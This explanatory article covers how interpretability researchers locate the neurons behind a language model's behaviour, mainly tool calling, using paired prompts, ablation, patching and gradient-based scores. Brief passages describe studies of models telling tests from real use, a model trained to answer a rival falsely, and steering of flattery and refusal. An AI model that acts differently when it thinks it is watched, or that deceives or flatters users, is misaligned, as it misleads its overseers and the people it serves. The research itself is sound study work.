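# Locating the weights behind a language model's behaviour with paired requests

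## Weights, neurons and what it means to locate a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, which are fixed numbers. A small model has about a billion of them, and a large one has hundreds of billions or more. Locating a behaviour means finding a small part of those weights that accounts for something the model does, such as calling a function when it could have answered in plain text. One way to look for that part is to give the model two nearly identical requests, only one of which triggers the behaviour, and compare the network's internal activity on each. This method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what a network does by the computations inside it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse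 in the Neuron Basis* that such results are useful because they may expose steps of reasoning that never reach the written answer, and because they provide a way to change what a model does.

### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds a correction to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. One example is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scalpel and Brush*. It has 28 layers, and its residual stream holds 1,536 numbers for each token.

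Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. If *h* is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

*h′* = *h* + Attention(norm(*h*))

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(norm(*h′*))

where "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size, and *h″* goes on to the next layer. After the last layer the model compares the stream with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The comparison gives each token a score, its logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

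Every block adds to the same vector, so the final stream is the sum of the starting vector and all the corrections. We can therefore ask how much any single part contributed. But later blocks respond to what earlier ones added, so removing one contribution also changes later ones.

### What one neuron does

The MLP blocks hold 75% of the weights in Koltcov and colleagues' model, and each block consists of 8,960 neurons, 250,880 in the whole model. In the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, among others, these neurons are gated. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out, a gated neuron has three weight vectors. Two of them, the gate vector *g* and the linear input vector *u*, take readings from the stream. The third, *d*, is what the neuron writes back. With *x* for the rescaled stream, the neuron computes

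*a* = Swish(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

and adds *a* × *d* to the stream. The product *g* · *x* is large when the stream points in roughly the direction of *g*. Swish (also known as SiLU) is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. The number *a* is the neuron's activation.

Suppose that on some token *g* · *x* is 3 and *u* · *x* is 2. Swish(3) is about 2.86, so *a* is about 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7 times *d* to the stream. If *u* · *x* were −2, the neuron would subtract 5.7 times *d* instead, so a neuron with a negative activation can still have a large effect. If *g* · *x* were −6, Swish would be close to 0 and the neuron would add almost nothing. The direction *d* is the same in every case, and only the size and sign of *a* change.

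An MLP block has three weight matrices. A neuron's weights are one row of the gate matrix, one row of the input matrix and one column of the output matrix, which in this model makes 3 × 1,536 = 4,608 weights. Koltcov and colleagues remove a neuron by setting these 4,608 weights to zero. Some studies below use "units" to mean coordinates of the residual stream. Researchers also disagree about whether a single neuron is a meaningful thing to study, which the section on scoring neurons discusses.

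### How activations can point to weights

A model uses the same weights for every prompt but computes new activations for each token. Anyone comparing how it processes two prompts can therefore only compare activations.

The comparison still leads back to weights, because each activation belongs to one neuron with its own rows and column. If a neuron's activation is 5.7 on one prompt and 0.2 on the other, its column accounts for 5.5 times *d* of the difference between the two streams. Adding this up over all neurons of a block gives the full difference in what the block wrote:

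difference in MLP output = Σ (*a*ᵢ on prompt 1 − *a*ᵢ on prompt 2) × *d*ᵢ

A list of neurons with large differences therefore also identifies the rows that detected the difference and the columns that passed it on. It does not show where the difference began, since those rows may only be responding to an earlier layer's output. It also omits any neuron that is equally active on both prompts, even if the behaviour requires it.

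### The request pair

A request pair consists of a target request, which brings out the behaviour, and a counterpart, which does not. The two prompts should otherwise differ as little as possible, so that comparing them is informative. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for the model Qwen3-8B. In one pair, both prompts describe the same function, write_file, which saves text to a file, and give the same instructions for calling it and the same small programming task. The target request begins "Save the function body in solve.py", and the model responds with a function call. The counterpart begins "Explore the function body in solve.py", and the model responds with text.

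Every internal difference between the two runs must come from that one verb, but it may have nothing to do with calling functions. "Save" and "explore" also differ in meaning, and some neurons will respond to that meaning whatever the model does next. The next section covers how to choose counterparts that keep such side effects small.

Other fields have used such contrasts for longer. Neuroscientists find the brain regions that process faces by scanning people while they look at faces and at other objects, and the regions that process language by contrasting sentences with lists of non-words. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* that subtracting one condition from the other cancels the activity common to both. Schwarz, Kreifelts and colleagues (2019) found in *Properties of face localizer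 activations and their application* that the choice of control pictures can affect whether a region counts as face-selective. Linguistics contributed the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "the parents are" and "the parents is". Around 2022, researchers attributed individual facts to small sets of MLP units, which they called knowledge neurons, and others introduced causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt with random noise and then restores internal values until the model produces the right fact again. That work is now mostly of historical interest. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) noted in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the noise method had already fallen out of frequent use, partly because the noise sometimes fails to disrupt the model, and they recommended pairs of real prompts instead.

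### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers can compare activations by observation alone, but to find out whether a neuron matters, they have to change its activation. Ablation sets the activation to zero or to a neutral value, such as the neuron's average over many prompts. Activation patching replaces the activation with the value the same neuron took on a different prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate patching with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". An experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, or activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces a chosen group of activations with the saved ones, and observes the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". Because both prompts are in English and concern a landmark's location, the patch changes the landmark and leaves the other information mostly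 unchanged, whereas zeroing the same activations would disturb all the information they carry.

With a request pair, patching can go in either direction. Copying values from the target request's run into the counterpart's run tests whether the behaviour appears, and copying values the other way tests whether it disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If a behaviour requires both component A and component B, switching on A alone in the counterpart's run does not produce it, because B is still missing, but switching off A in the target's run stops it. If either component is enough, switching on A produces the behaviour, but switching off A has no effect, because B still produces it.

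### Four meanings of "located"

Saying that a behaviour is located in certain neurons can mean that the neurons detect it, that removing them stops it, that activating them produces it, or that no other set would do as well. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and published work often fails to distinguish them. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half can be read as stronger than their methods support. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to the findings themselves.

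**Detecting the behaviour.** This requires only that activations differ consistently between target requests and their counterparts, including on held-out pairs that weren't used to choose the neurons. Such a difference doesn't show that the output depends on those neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes detection from dependence by multiplying the difference in activation by a gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if the activation changed slightly. A neuron can have a large difference in activation but a gradient near zero.

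Jamaa and colleagues show that detection can fail badly as a guide to which units a behaviour depends on. They contrasted ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs to find units for reasoning about other minds, and hard with easy arithmetic to find units for mathematics. Across 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, zeroing the top 1% of units did no more damage on the matching tests than zeroing random or barely active ones. The arithmetic units even mattered more for the tests about other minds than the units chosen for that purpose. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) got better results with grammatical minimal pairs in seven models. Zeroing the top 1% of units lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, against 1.68% for random units, though the drop ranged from 0.76% to 20.91%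 across models. The sentences in each pair were much more closely matched than Jamaa's stories and sums, and there were 500 pairs for each grammatical phenomenon. That may explain the better results, but the tasks and most of the models were different too.

**Showing that removal stops the behaviour** takes an ablation, or a patch from the counterpart, together with the same intervention on randomly chosen neurons. Even then, the result can be less specific than it looks. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B to choose capital cities from two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random ones had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations hardly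 varied from question to question, so the model seems to have relied on a steady signal from them, not on information about any particular city.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar problem with larger components, namely whole MLP blocks and attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block). Ablating the components selected for one task hurt that task about as much as ablating those selected for another. A removal test therefore needs a comparison with other behaviours as well as with random neurons. Removal can also make an important component look minor, because a network may have backups that take over when a component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backups made up for about 70% of the loss.

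The natural way to test whether activating neurons produces the behaviour is to patch them, copying their values from the target request into the counterpart. Yavuz did something close to this with questions that take two steps. The answer to one was Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, and the intermediate step was Simba, the main character. Copying in the values of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" changed the model's answer from Scar to Simba. In three models of between one and two billion parameters, such patches changed the answer to the intermediate one for 28 of 32 questions, while patches to random neurons did so for none. However, values from unrelated two-step questions also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was simply disruption.

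Producing a behaviour by artificially pushing on part of a model gives a means of control. Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding more than that, since the push may work by a route the model does not normally use. The evidence is more convincing when the behaviour can be both produced and removed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, counts the evidence as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it and the effect carries over to held-out examples.

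Testing the claim that **no other set would do** requires searching for other sets, which these tests don't involve. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did so in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using GPT-2, an older model. The task was to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They searched for a small set of connections between components that could do the task with all others switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. Both sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, scored 100%. The two sets shared 96 connections, a Jaccard overlap (shared connections divided by all those found in either set) of 4.1%, which is close to chance.

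Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons and found alternative sets even within these groups. In 17 of the 28 questions where the full group tipped the margin, two subsets with no neurons in common could each tip it alone. The other 11 questions are weak evidence of uniqueness, because the search covered only the 12 neurons already selected.

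## Writing the request pairs

All four kinds of claim start from a set of request pairs, and a flaw in the pairs affects every later step. For example, if the target requests are all longer than their counterparts, the highest-scoring neurons may simply respond to length.

### Building a set of pairs

The first step is to define the behaviour so that a program can check for it in the output. A program can check whether "the response opens with a function call", but not whether "the model wants to use a tool". Qwen3 models begin each call with a special marker, so Gong and colleagues counted a call whenever that marker was the most probable first token. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied how models choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They measured the difference between the two words' log-probabilities, which also shows how strongly the model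 favours one form.

Another advantage of defining a behaviour by its first token is that the two runs still differ only in the prompt at that point, whereas later tokens also depend on what the model has already written. But such a definition covers only the start of the behaviour, so Gong and colleagues' measure, for example, doesn't show whether a call had valid arguments.

The next step is to choose the one feature that will differ between the two requests. In the "save" and "explore" pair, it was the verb. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) pairs the same content with instructions to answer truthfully or falsely. Everything else should stay the same: the task, the available functions, the format instructions and the length of the prompt.

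If the verb is one token in one prompt and two in the other, every later word shifts by one position, and comparing the tenth token in each prompt means comparing different words. The writer can choose verbs with equal numbers of tokens, or compare activations only at the last token, which is the same in both prompts. Marks and colleagues averaged effects across examples at each position when their sentences followed a template. For free text, where the tenth token has no fixed role, they summed the effects over positions before averaging.

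The researcher then runs the model on every pair, because a request written to bring out a behaviour often fails to. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave models 4,000 arithmetic problems and a calculator. They counted a problem as needing the calculator if the model got it wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. Qwen3-8B called the calculator for 76% of the problems that needed it, but also for 45% of those that didn't. If a researcher paired the two kinds of problem at random, the model would call the calculator for the one that needed it and not for the other in only about 42% of pairs. The rest would add noise or even count against the behaviour, so researchers usually discard them.

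Discarding pairs narrows what the result covers, because it leaves out requests on which the model wavers, and the model may handle those differently. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their account of how the decision forms may not apply to prompts built differently. They also chose the pairs and verbs separately for each model, so a difference between two models could come from the prompts.

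Filtering loosely matched pairs can also strengthen the influence of accidental differences in wording. Suppose the verb and some accidental wording both affect whether the model calls a function. The pairs that pass the filter will tend to be those in which the wording pushes the model the same way as the verb. Pairs that differ in only one word avoid this problem. It helps to report what share of the pairs passed, and to also test the final mask (the set of selected neurons) on unfiltered requests.

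Before computing any scores, the researcher sets aside the held-out pairs and uses the rest, the discovery pairs, to select neurons. The held-out pairs should use different wordings from the discovery pairs. Gong and colleagues' 300 discovery pairs and 200 held-out pairs draw on the same ten verbs, so a neuron that responded only to those verbs would pass the held-out test. To test new wordings, they wrote separate requests, some with verbs such as "retrieve" and "dispatch" and some with no instruction verb.

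### Why a close counterpart reduces noise

Let *X* be a neuron's activation on the target request, *Y* its activation on the counterpart, and *D* = *X* − *Y*. The variance of *D* is its average squared distance from its mean, and it measures how much the difference fluctuates from pair to pair. If *x* and *y* are the distances of *X* and *Y* from their own means, then

Var(*D*) = average of (*x* − *y*)²

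= average of *x*² + average of *y*² − 2 × average of *xy*

= Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

The last term, the covariance, is large when the two activations rise and fall together. They usually do in a close pair, because the two prompts share most of what affects the neuron, such as the topic and the programming language. Subtraction cancels these shared influences.

Suppose both variances are 1, so that the covariance equals the correlation. The variance of the difference *D* is then 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2 for matched prompts with a correlation of 0.9, and 2.0 for independent prompts. The variance of an average over *n* pairs is Var(*D*)/*n*, so 20 matched pairs give 0.2/20 = 0.01. Reaching the same precision with unmatched pairs takes 200, ten times as many. A low-noise counterpart is one close enough to reduce the variance this much.

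Precision matters because the search covers so many neurons. Even if none of the 250,880 neurons in the small Qwen model described earlier responds to the behaviour, about 680 will show an average difference more than three standard errors from zero by chance, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution. (The standard error is the square root of the variance of the average.) Three standard errors come to 0.3 with 20 matched pairs and 0.95 with 20 unmatched pairs. A neuron with a true difference of 0.5 will therefore usually pass this threshold if the pairs are matched, but not if they are unmatched.

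The correlation of 0.9 is an illustration, and real correlations vary from neuron to neuron. To get the full benefit of matching, the score has to use the differences within pairs. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ranked units with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by an estimate of its standard error. That estimate adds the variances of the two averages but leaves out their covariance. Matching still makes the difference more precise, but the test overestimates its standard error.

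### Confounds that more pairs cannot remove

Matching reduces random variation. It does nothing about a feature that accompanies the behaviour in every pair, such as a particular verb, a longer prompt or the word "please". If *b* is the effect of the behaviour on a neuron, *c* the effect of this constant companion and *eᵢ* the random error in pair *i*, then

*Dᵢ* = *b* + *c* + *eᵢ*

As the number of pairs grows, the errors average out and the result approaches *b* + *c*. Consider a neuron that responds to "please" with *c* = 1 but doesn't respond to the behaviour, so *b* = 0. With a variance of 0.2, the average is near 1 for both 20 and 2,000 pairs, although the correct value is 0. The standard error falls from 0.1 to 0.01, which makes the wrong answer look more certain.

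The simplest cure is to put "please" in both prompts or in neither. Where that isn't possible, a two-by-two design varies the behaviour and the suspected confound separately. Suppose a neuron has these average activations:

| | With "please" | Without "please" |
|---|---|---|
| Function call | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Text answer | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Comparing only polite requests that led to calls with plain requests that led to text gives a difference of 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0. The full table separates this into two effects. The effect of the behaviour is the average of 3.0 − 2.5 and 1.5 − 1.0, which is 0.5. The effect of "please" is the average of 3.0 − 1.5 and 2.5 − 1.0, which is 1.5. So three quarters of the original difference came from politeness. If the effect of the behaviour had differed between polite and plain requests, the neuron would have been responding to the combination of politeness and behaviour,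 which a single comparison also can't reveal.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used this design to re-examine evidence that language models distinguish tests from ordinary use. Earlier studies had trained linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of activations, to tell benchmark questions from chat messages. But benchmark questions also come in rigid formats such as multiple choice. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for benchmark questions and chat messages matched for length, then tested it on chat messages rewritten in benchmark format and on conversational test items. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten chat messages as tests, but none of the conversational test items.

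A second probe, trained on all four combinations of purpose and format, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and recognised all the conversational test items. Its success is weaker evidence that the model represents a prompt's purpose than the first probe's failure is of a confound, which is clear. The second probe had trained on examples from the same four sources and may have learned to recognise those sources. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead uses 16 matched pairs that share a task, style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests a test or real use. This removes the difference in format, but a neuron that responds to words like "benchmark" could still score highly.

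Testing on held-out pairs does not reveal a confound that those pairs share. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, describes the extreme case, perfect aliasing, in which two labels agree on every example, so the data cannot show which of them a probe has learned. In his experiments, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. Two probes for the truth both scored 100% on held-out ally prompts. The difference between them could only show up on prompts where the labels disagree, such as the rival prompts. On those, where 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, one probe scored 0.986 and the other scored 0.080, so it ranked the answers almost exactly backwards.

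For function calls the verb is an awkward confound, because changing the verb is what makes the model switch. Gong and colleagues ran an experiment that suggests a way round this. They crossed two verbs with two functions, one that writes a file and one that submits a review, and counted how often Qwen3-8B made a call:

| | File-writing function | Review function |
|---|---|---|
| "Write" | 100% | 34% |
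| "Review" | 4% | 100% |

With the file-writing function, the target request uses "write" and the counterpart uses "review". With the review function, the words are swapped. If *b* is the effect of the behaviour and *v* is the effect of reading "write" instead of "review", the file-writing pairs give a difference of *b* + *v* and the review pairs give *b* − *v*, so the average is *b*. The 34% of "write" requests that still led to a call would have to be excluded. Even then, the model calls a function when the request fits it, so the design cannot separate neurons that register the fit from neurons that carry the decision to call.

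### Counterparts for a function call

The choice of counterpart determines which part of the process the contrast picks out. Take the target request "Check the weather in Oslo", given to a model with a weather function. At least four counterparts are possible:

| Counterpart | Example | What the contrast isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Tool absent | The same request, with no weather function in the prompt | The description of the function and how to call it |
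| Tool present but not needed | "Check the spelling of Oslo" | The need for outside information |
| Discussion instead of action | "Discuss the weather in Oslo" | The decision to act, plus the meaning of the verb |
| Another tool called | "Check the time in Oslo", with a clock function also on offer | The choice of function |

Removing the tool from one prompt in a pair changes a large part of that prompt and may not even stop the calls. When Gong and colleagues deleted the function's description but kept the instructions for formatting a call, the average probability of a call rose from 0.004 to 0.41 for requests with verbs like "discuss", and from 0.85 to 0.95 for requests with neutral verbs like "handle". Deleting the format instructions instead lowered it to less than one in a million for both. Comparing against a prompt with no tools may therefore mostly identify neurons that respond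 to the format instructions.

A counterpart that keeps the whole setup but doesn't need the tool isolates the need for the tool rather than the call itself. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that in all six models tested, a linear probe could predict from activations, before the model wrote anything, whether a request needed a tool. But when Cheng and colleagues fitted one direction in the model's activations to the need for a tool and another to the actual call, the two were nearly at right angles in the late layers at the last token of the prompt. Neurons selected for need may therefore have little to do with the call. A better contrast for the call would compare problems that all needed the calculator, some of which led to a call and some of which did not. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 438 such problems and did not call it on 140.

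Asking for discussion comes closest to isolating the decision to call a function, since the task, functions and format can all stay the same. But it also discourages calls, so it is not a neutral baseline. In one set of 300 tasks, the model made a call 87% of the time with neutral verbs, 100% with verbs like "write" and 0% with verbs like "discuss". Most of the contrast is therefore between the neutral request and the discussion request, and many high-scoring neurons may be ones that suppress calls.

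When both prompts in a pair lead to a function call, subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancels the activity common to all calls and leaves the activity tied to the choice of function. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over requests for each of 15 functions, then added the difference between two of these averages to the model's activations during a new run. In eight models, this switched the call to the intended function in 56–78% of held-out cases.

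Requests for different functions usually differ in topic too, and a separate text encoder given only the request identified the function about as well as the model's activations did. Wu and colleagues therefore also tested a set of airline functions, which all share a topic. Their method still worked in 52% of cases on one model and 44% on another, so topic cannot be the whole explanation. Function names can also share a first token, as did the four of the 15 that began with "get", which leaves nothing to compare at that point.

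The discussion counterpart is the best starting point for studying the decision to call a function, and the others can serve as checks. A neuron that tracks this decision should respond differently to the target request than to any counterpart that gets a text answer. Its response should hardly change when the model calls a different function.

### Behaviours that unfold over a long response

Some behaviours can't be identified from a single token. A poem and a piece of prose may open with the same word, and flattery can run through a whole review. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that scores entire responses instead. The method selects attention heads, but its way of building pairs would work for neurons too.

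For each of three behaviours the team prepared 50 pairs of prompts that differ in one token, such as "Respond in verse" and "Respond in prose", each followed by the same question. The model answered both prompts, always choosing the most probable next token, and a second language model checked that the behaviour was present in one answer and absent from the other. The team then ran the prose prompt again while patching in one head's output from the verse prompt, and computed

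score = log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

where both probabilities come from the patched run. Without the patch this difference would be the same for every head, so leaving it out doesn't affect the ranking. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and small effects therefore add up. A patch that makes each of 128 tokens 5% more likely raises the total by about 6.2, though no single token would reveal much.

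To test the ranking, the team pushed the top heads towards the target behaviour. They counted a response as a success only if it showed that behaviour and remained fluent and relevant. Averaged over many settings, including poor ones, the success rate was 40%, compared with 34% for heads chosen by linear probes and 27% for random heads.

The quality of the pairs varies across the three behaviours. Each refusal pair changes a different word, as in "Instructions to plant a bomb" and "Instructions to plant a flower". The effects of individual words can therefore average out, although the difference between harmful and harmless topics remains. For flattery, all 50 pairs contrast "I love this haiku" with "I hate this haiku", so they can't distinguish a head that only detects a positive or negative opinion from one that adjusts the model's feedback to please the user.

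On those prompts, steering just a random 3% of heads succeeded every time. On held-out prompts from another dataset, success fell to 10–30% for flattery, compared with 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse. The repeated wording may partly explain the drop, but the held-out prompts also differed in subject and task.

Another option is to delete the instruction. *Weight Patching* (2026) does this for instruction-following, which also has to persist through a long response, and compares activations at one chosen position. Deletion works when an instruction has no natural opposite, but it shortens the prompt, which swapping "verse" for "prose" avoids.

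### Minimal pairs in grammar

Grammar provides the cleanest pairs, because one small change can determine which next word is correct. Marks and colleagues change only whether the subject is singular or plural. After "The secretary near the cars" the verb should be "has", and after "The secretaries near the cars" it should be "have". The word "cars" is plural in both, so a neuron that responds only to the nearest noun cancels out when the two are compared. The output to check is a single word, so no second model has to judge it.

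Changing the wording of a request can change which early-layer components process it. Marks and colleagues found that these components tend to process specific words. Their held-out sentences used different words from the discovery sentences, so they left the first third of the selected network out of the evaluation.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues used BLiMP, which contains 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. One sentence in each pair is correct and the other contains an error. When they split the pairs for a phenomenon in half and selected the top 1% of units from each half, the two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, averaged over seven models. As a control, they repeated the procedure using only correct sentences, half of them randomly labelled as errors. The overlap dropped to 1.03%, about what chance would give. The agreement between the halves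 therefore cannot be explained by some units simply being more active or more variable than others.

Comparing two of the phenomena also shows whether the selected units depend on which word is changed. Both concern agreement between a determiner and a noun, but the error comes from changing the noun in one ("this books") and the determiner in the other ("these book"). The units selected for the two phenomena overlapped by 86%, so most of them did not depend on which word had changed.

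Some pairs of phenomena shared as little as 0.05% of their selected units, and no unit appeared in all 67 selections in any of the seven models. If these units responded to any error, or to any surprising word, all 67 phenomena should have selected much the same ones. *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* applies the same kind of contrast to every neuron in Qwen3 and adds pairs that test knowledge of concepts. Neurons separated the grammatical pairs best in early layers and the conceptual pairs best in middle to late layers, which a general response to errors would not explain either.

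## Scoring neurons by how differently they respond

The researcher runs the model on both prompts of each pair and records every neuron's activation, then computes a contrast score for each neuron. This score measures how differently the model uses the neuron on target requests and on their counterparts. The scores that require the least compute use only the recorded activations. Others also estimate how much the neuron affects the output, and they can rank quite different neurons highest.

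### Differences and gradients

Let *Dᵢ* again be a neuron's activation on the target request of pair *i* minus its activation on the counterpart. The simplest score is the mean difference over *n* pairs:

*δ* = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *Dₙ*) / *n*

This requires running the model twice per pair. Researchers usually rank neurons by the size of *δ* and ignore its sign, because a neuron that is more active on the counterpart may suppress the behaviour.

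The trouble with *δ* is that activations have no common unit. If we double every entry of a neuron's input vector *u* and halve every entry of its output vector *d*, the neuron writes exactly what it wrote before and the model's output stays the same, but *δ* is twice as large. Multiplying *δ* by the length of *d* removes this ambiguity. So does dividing it by its spread:

standardised difference = *δ* / *s*

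where *s* is the standard deviation of *Dᵢ* across pairs, the square root of its variance. A value of 2 means that the average difference is twice its typical fluctuation. With few pairs *s* is itself imprecise, and some neurons will have a very small *s* by luck. Adding a small constant to *s* keeps them from jumping to the top.

A neuron can have a large standardised difference and still not matter for the output. To find out, one could patch each neuron in turn, but in a model with 250,880 neurons that means 250,880 extra runs per pair. Gradients give an estimate for all neurons at once. The researcher chooses an output *m*, for example the logit of the token that opens a function call minus the logit of the likeliest first word of a text answer. The gradient ∂*m*/∂*a* is the change in *m* per unit of activation, and the score is the average over pairs of

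*Dᵢ* × ∂*m*/∂*a*

This estimates how far *m* would fall if the neuron took its value from the counterpart. The gradients of all neurons come from one backward pass, a calculation that goes through the network in reverse and takes about twice as long as an ordinary run.

The estimate relies on the effect staying proportional to the change in activation over the whole distance between the two activations. Integrated gradients doesn't need this assumption, because it averages the gradient at several points between them. With enough points, and with one neuron varied at a time, the score equals the effect of patching. In practice, researchers vary many neurons together to save time, so the score is still an approximation.

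### Four neurons, four rankings

The following neurons are invented. For simplicity, each neuron's gradients are the same in every pair.

| Neuron | *δ* | *s* | *δ* / *s* | Gradient on the target request | *δ* × gradient | *δ* × average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8.0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
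| D | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.80 |

Each score ranks a different neuron first. Neuron A has the largest mean difference because it is highly active in general, so small changes in wording produce large swings in its activation. It has almost no influence on the output. Neuron B changes very little, but by nearly the same amount in every pair, as a neuron that detects the word "save" would.

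Neuron C has an unremarkable difference, but each unit of it changes the output by 0.8. A single gradient underestimates the effect of neuron D. Suppose that D keeps shut the gate of a later neuron that promotes text answers. On the target request, lowering D's activation slightly leaves the gate firmly shut, so the gradient is close to zero. Lowering the activation by 2, to its value on the counterpart, opens the gate and the output falls by 1.8. Ranking by raw difference puts A first, but someone looking for neurons that detect the difference between the prompts would choose B, and someone planning an intervention would choose C and D.

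### Relevance propagation and sparse classifiers

Plain gradients can also vanish because Swish has a minimum. At an input of −1.28, its value is −0.28 and its slope is zero. If a later neuron's gate is at that point, every earlier neuron that feeds it gets a gradient of zero along that path, although together they produce the −0.28. Relevance propagation uses a different slope. Swish(*z*) equals *z* × σ(*z*), where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. RelP (relevance patching), the version that Arora and colleagues use, holds σ(*z*) fixed at its current value and treats it as the slope. At −1.28 this slope is 0.22, and −1.28 × 0.22 gives Swish's actual value of −0.28. RelP also holds fixed the divisor in each normalisation and the weights with which attention mixes tokens.

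The multiplication inside a gated neuron needs one more rule. In the first section's example, *g* · *x* was 3, *u* · *x* was 2 and the activation was 5.7. Multiplying each reading by its slope gives each a credit of 5.7, or 11.4 in total. RelP halves the gradient at the multiplication so that the credits add up to the activation. Otherwise the credit would double every time a path passed through an MLP block.

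The score is then *Dᵢ* times this modified gradient. Computing it takes one backward pass, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients, and RelP selected a better set of neurons in almost every comparison. RelP requires more programming, because the researcher has to rewrite the backward pass for each architecture. This extra work may not be worthwhile for larger components. On a benchmark of connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks, plain difference times gradient did as well as RelP. Both had an average error of 0.08, where 0 is perfect and a random selection scores 0.74.

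All the scores so far treat neurons one at a time. A sparse classifier instead looks for a small group of *k* neurons that together identify the target requests:

P(target request) = σ(*b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + … + *wₖaₖ*)

Training sets the numbers *b* and *w*, and a search selects which neurons to include. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained such classifiers to detect features of a language model's input and varied *k* to see how many neurons it took to detect each feature. With *k* = 1, the search finds the best single detector. With *k* = 2, 250,880 neurons form about 31 billion possible pairs, so researchers narrow the search, for example by considering only neurons with a large mean difference.

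The group can include neurons that do not respond to the behaviour and omit neurons that do. For example, one neuron's activation may reflect both the behaviour and the topic, while another's reflects only the topic. Subtracting the second from the first isolates the behaviour, so a good classifier includes both. If ten neurons carry the same signal, the classifier may keep only one, and which one it keeps can change with the choice of pairs.

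### Contrastive neuron attribution

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, built a complete method on the cheapest of these scores, the mean difference. Their contrastive neuron attribution needs one set of prompts with the property of interest and another set without it. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on every prompt and record each neuron's activation at the last token.
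2. For each neuron, subtract its average activation on the second set from its average on the first.
3. Remove neurons that are active on nearly every prompt. To find them, run a varied collection of prompts and flag any neuron that is among the top 0.1% of activations on at least 80% of them.
4. Rank the remaining neurons of all layers together by the size of the difference, and keep the top 0.1%.

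In the small Qwen model this would keep about 250 neurons. The method needs no gradients or training, so it is practical even for models with 70 billion parameters.

The third step matters because the score depends on the scale of a neuron's activations. If a neuron's activation is around 50 on every prompt and fluctuates by 5%, it can show a difference of 2.5 by chance and outrank neurons that respond only to the behaviour. Arora and colleagues likewise excluded 12 neurons by hand from part of their work because they were active on every dataset and at many tokens. But such a filter can remove neurons that the behaviour requires. The neurons that Yavuz's model relied on for capital cities, for example, hardly varied from question to question.

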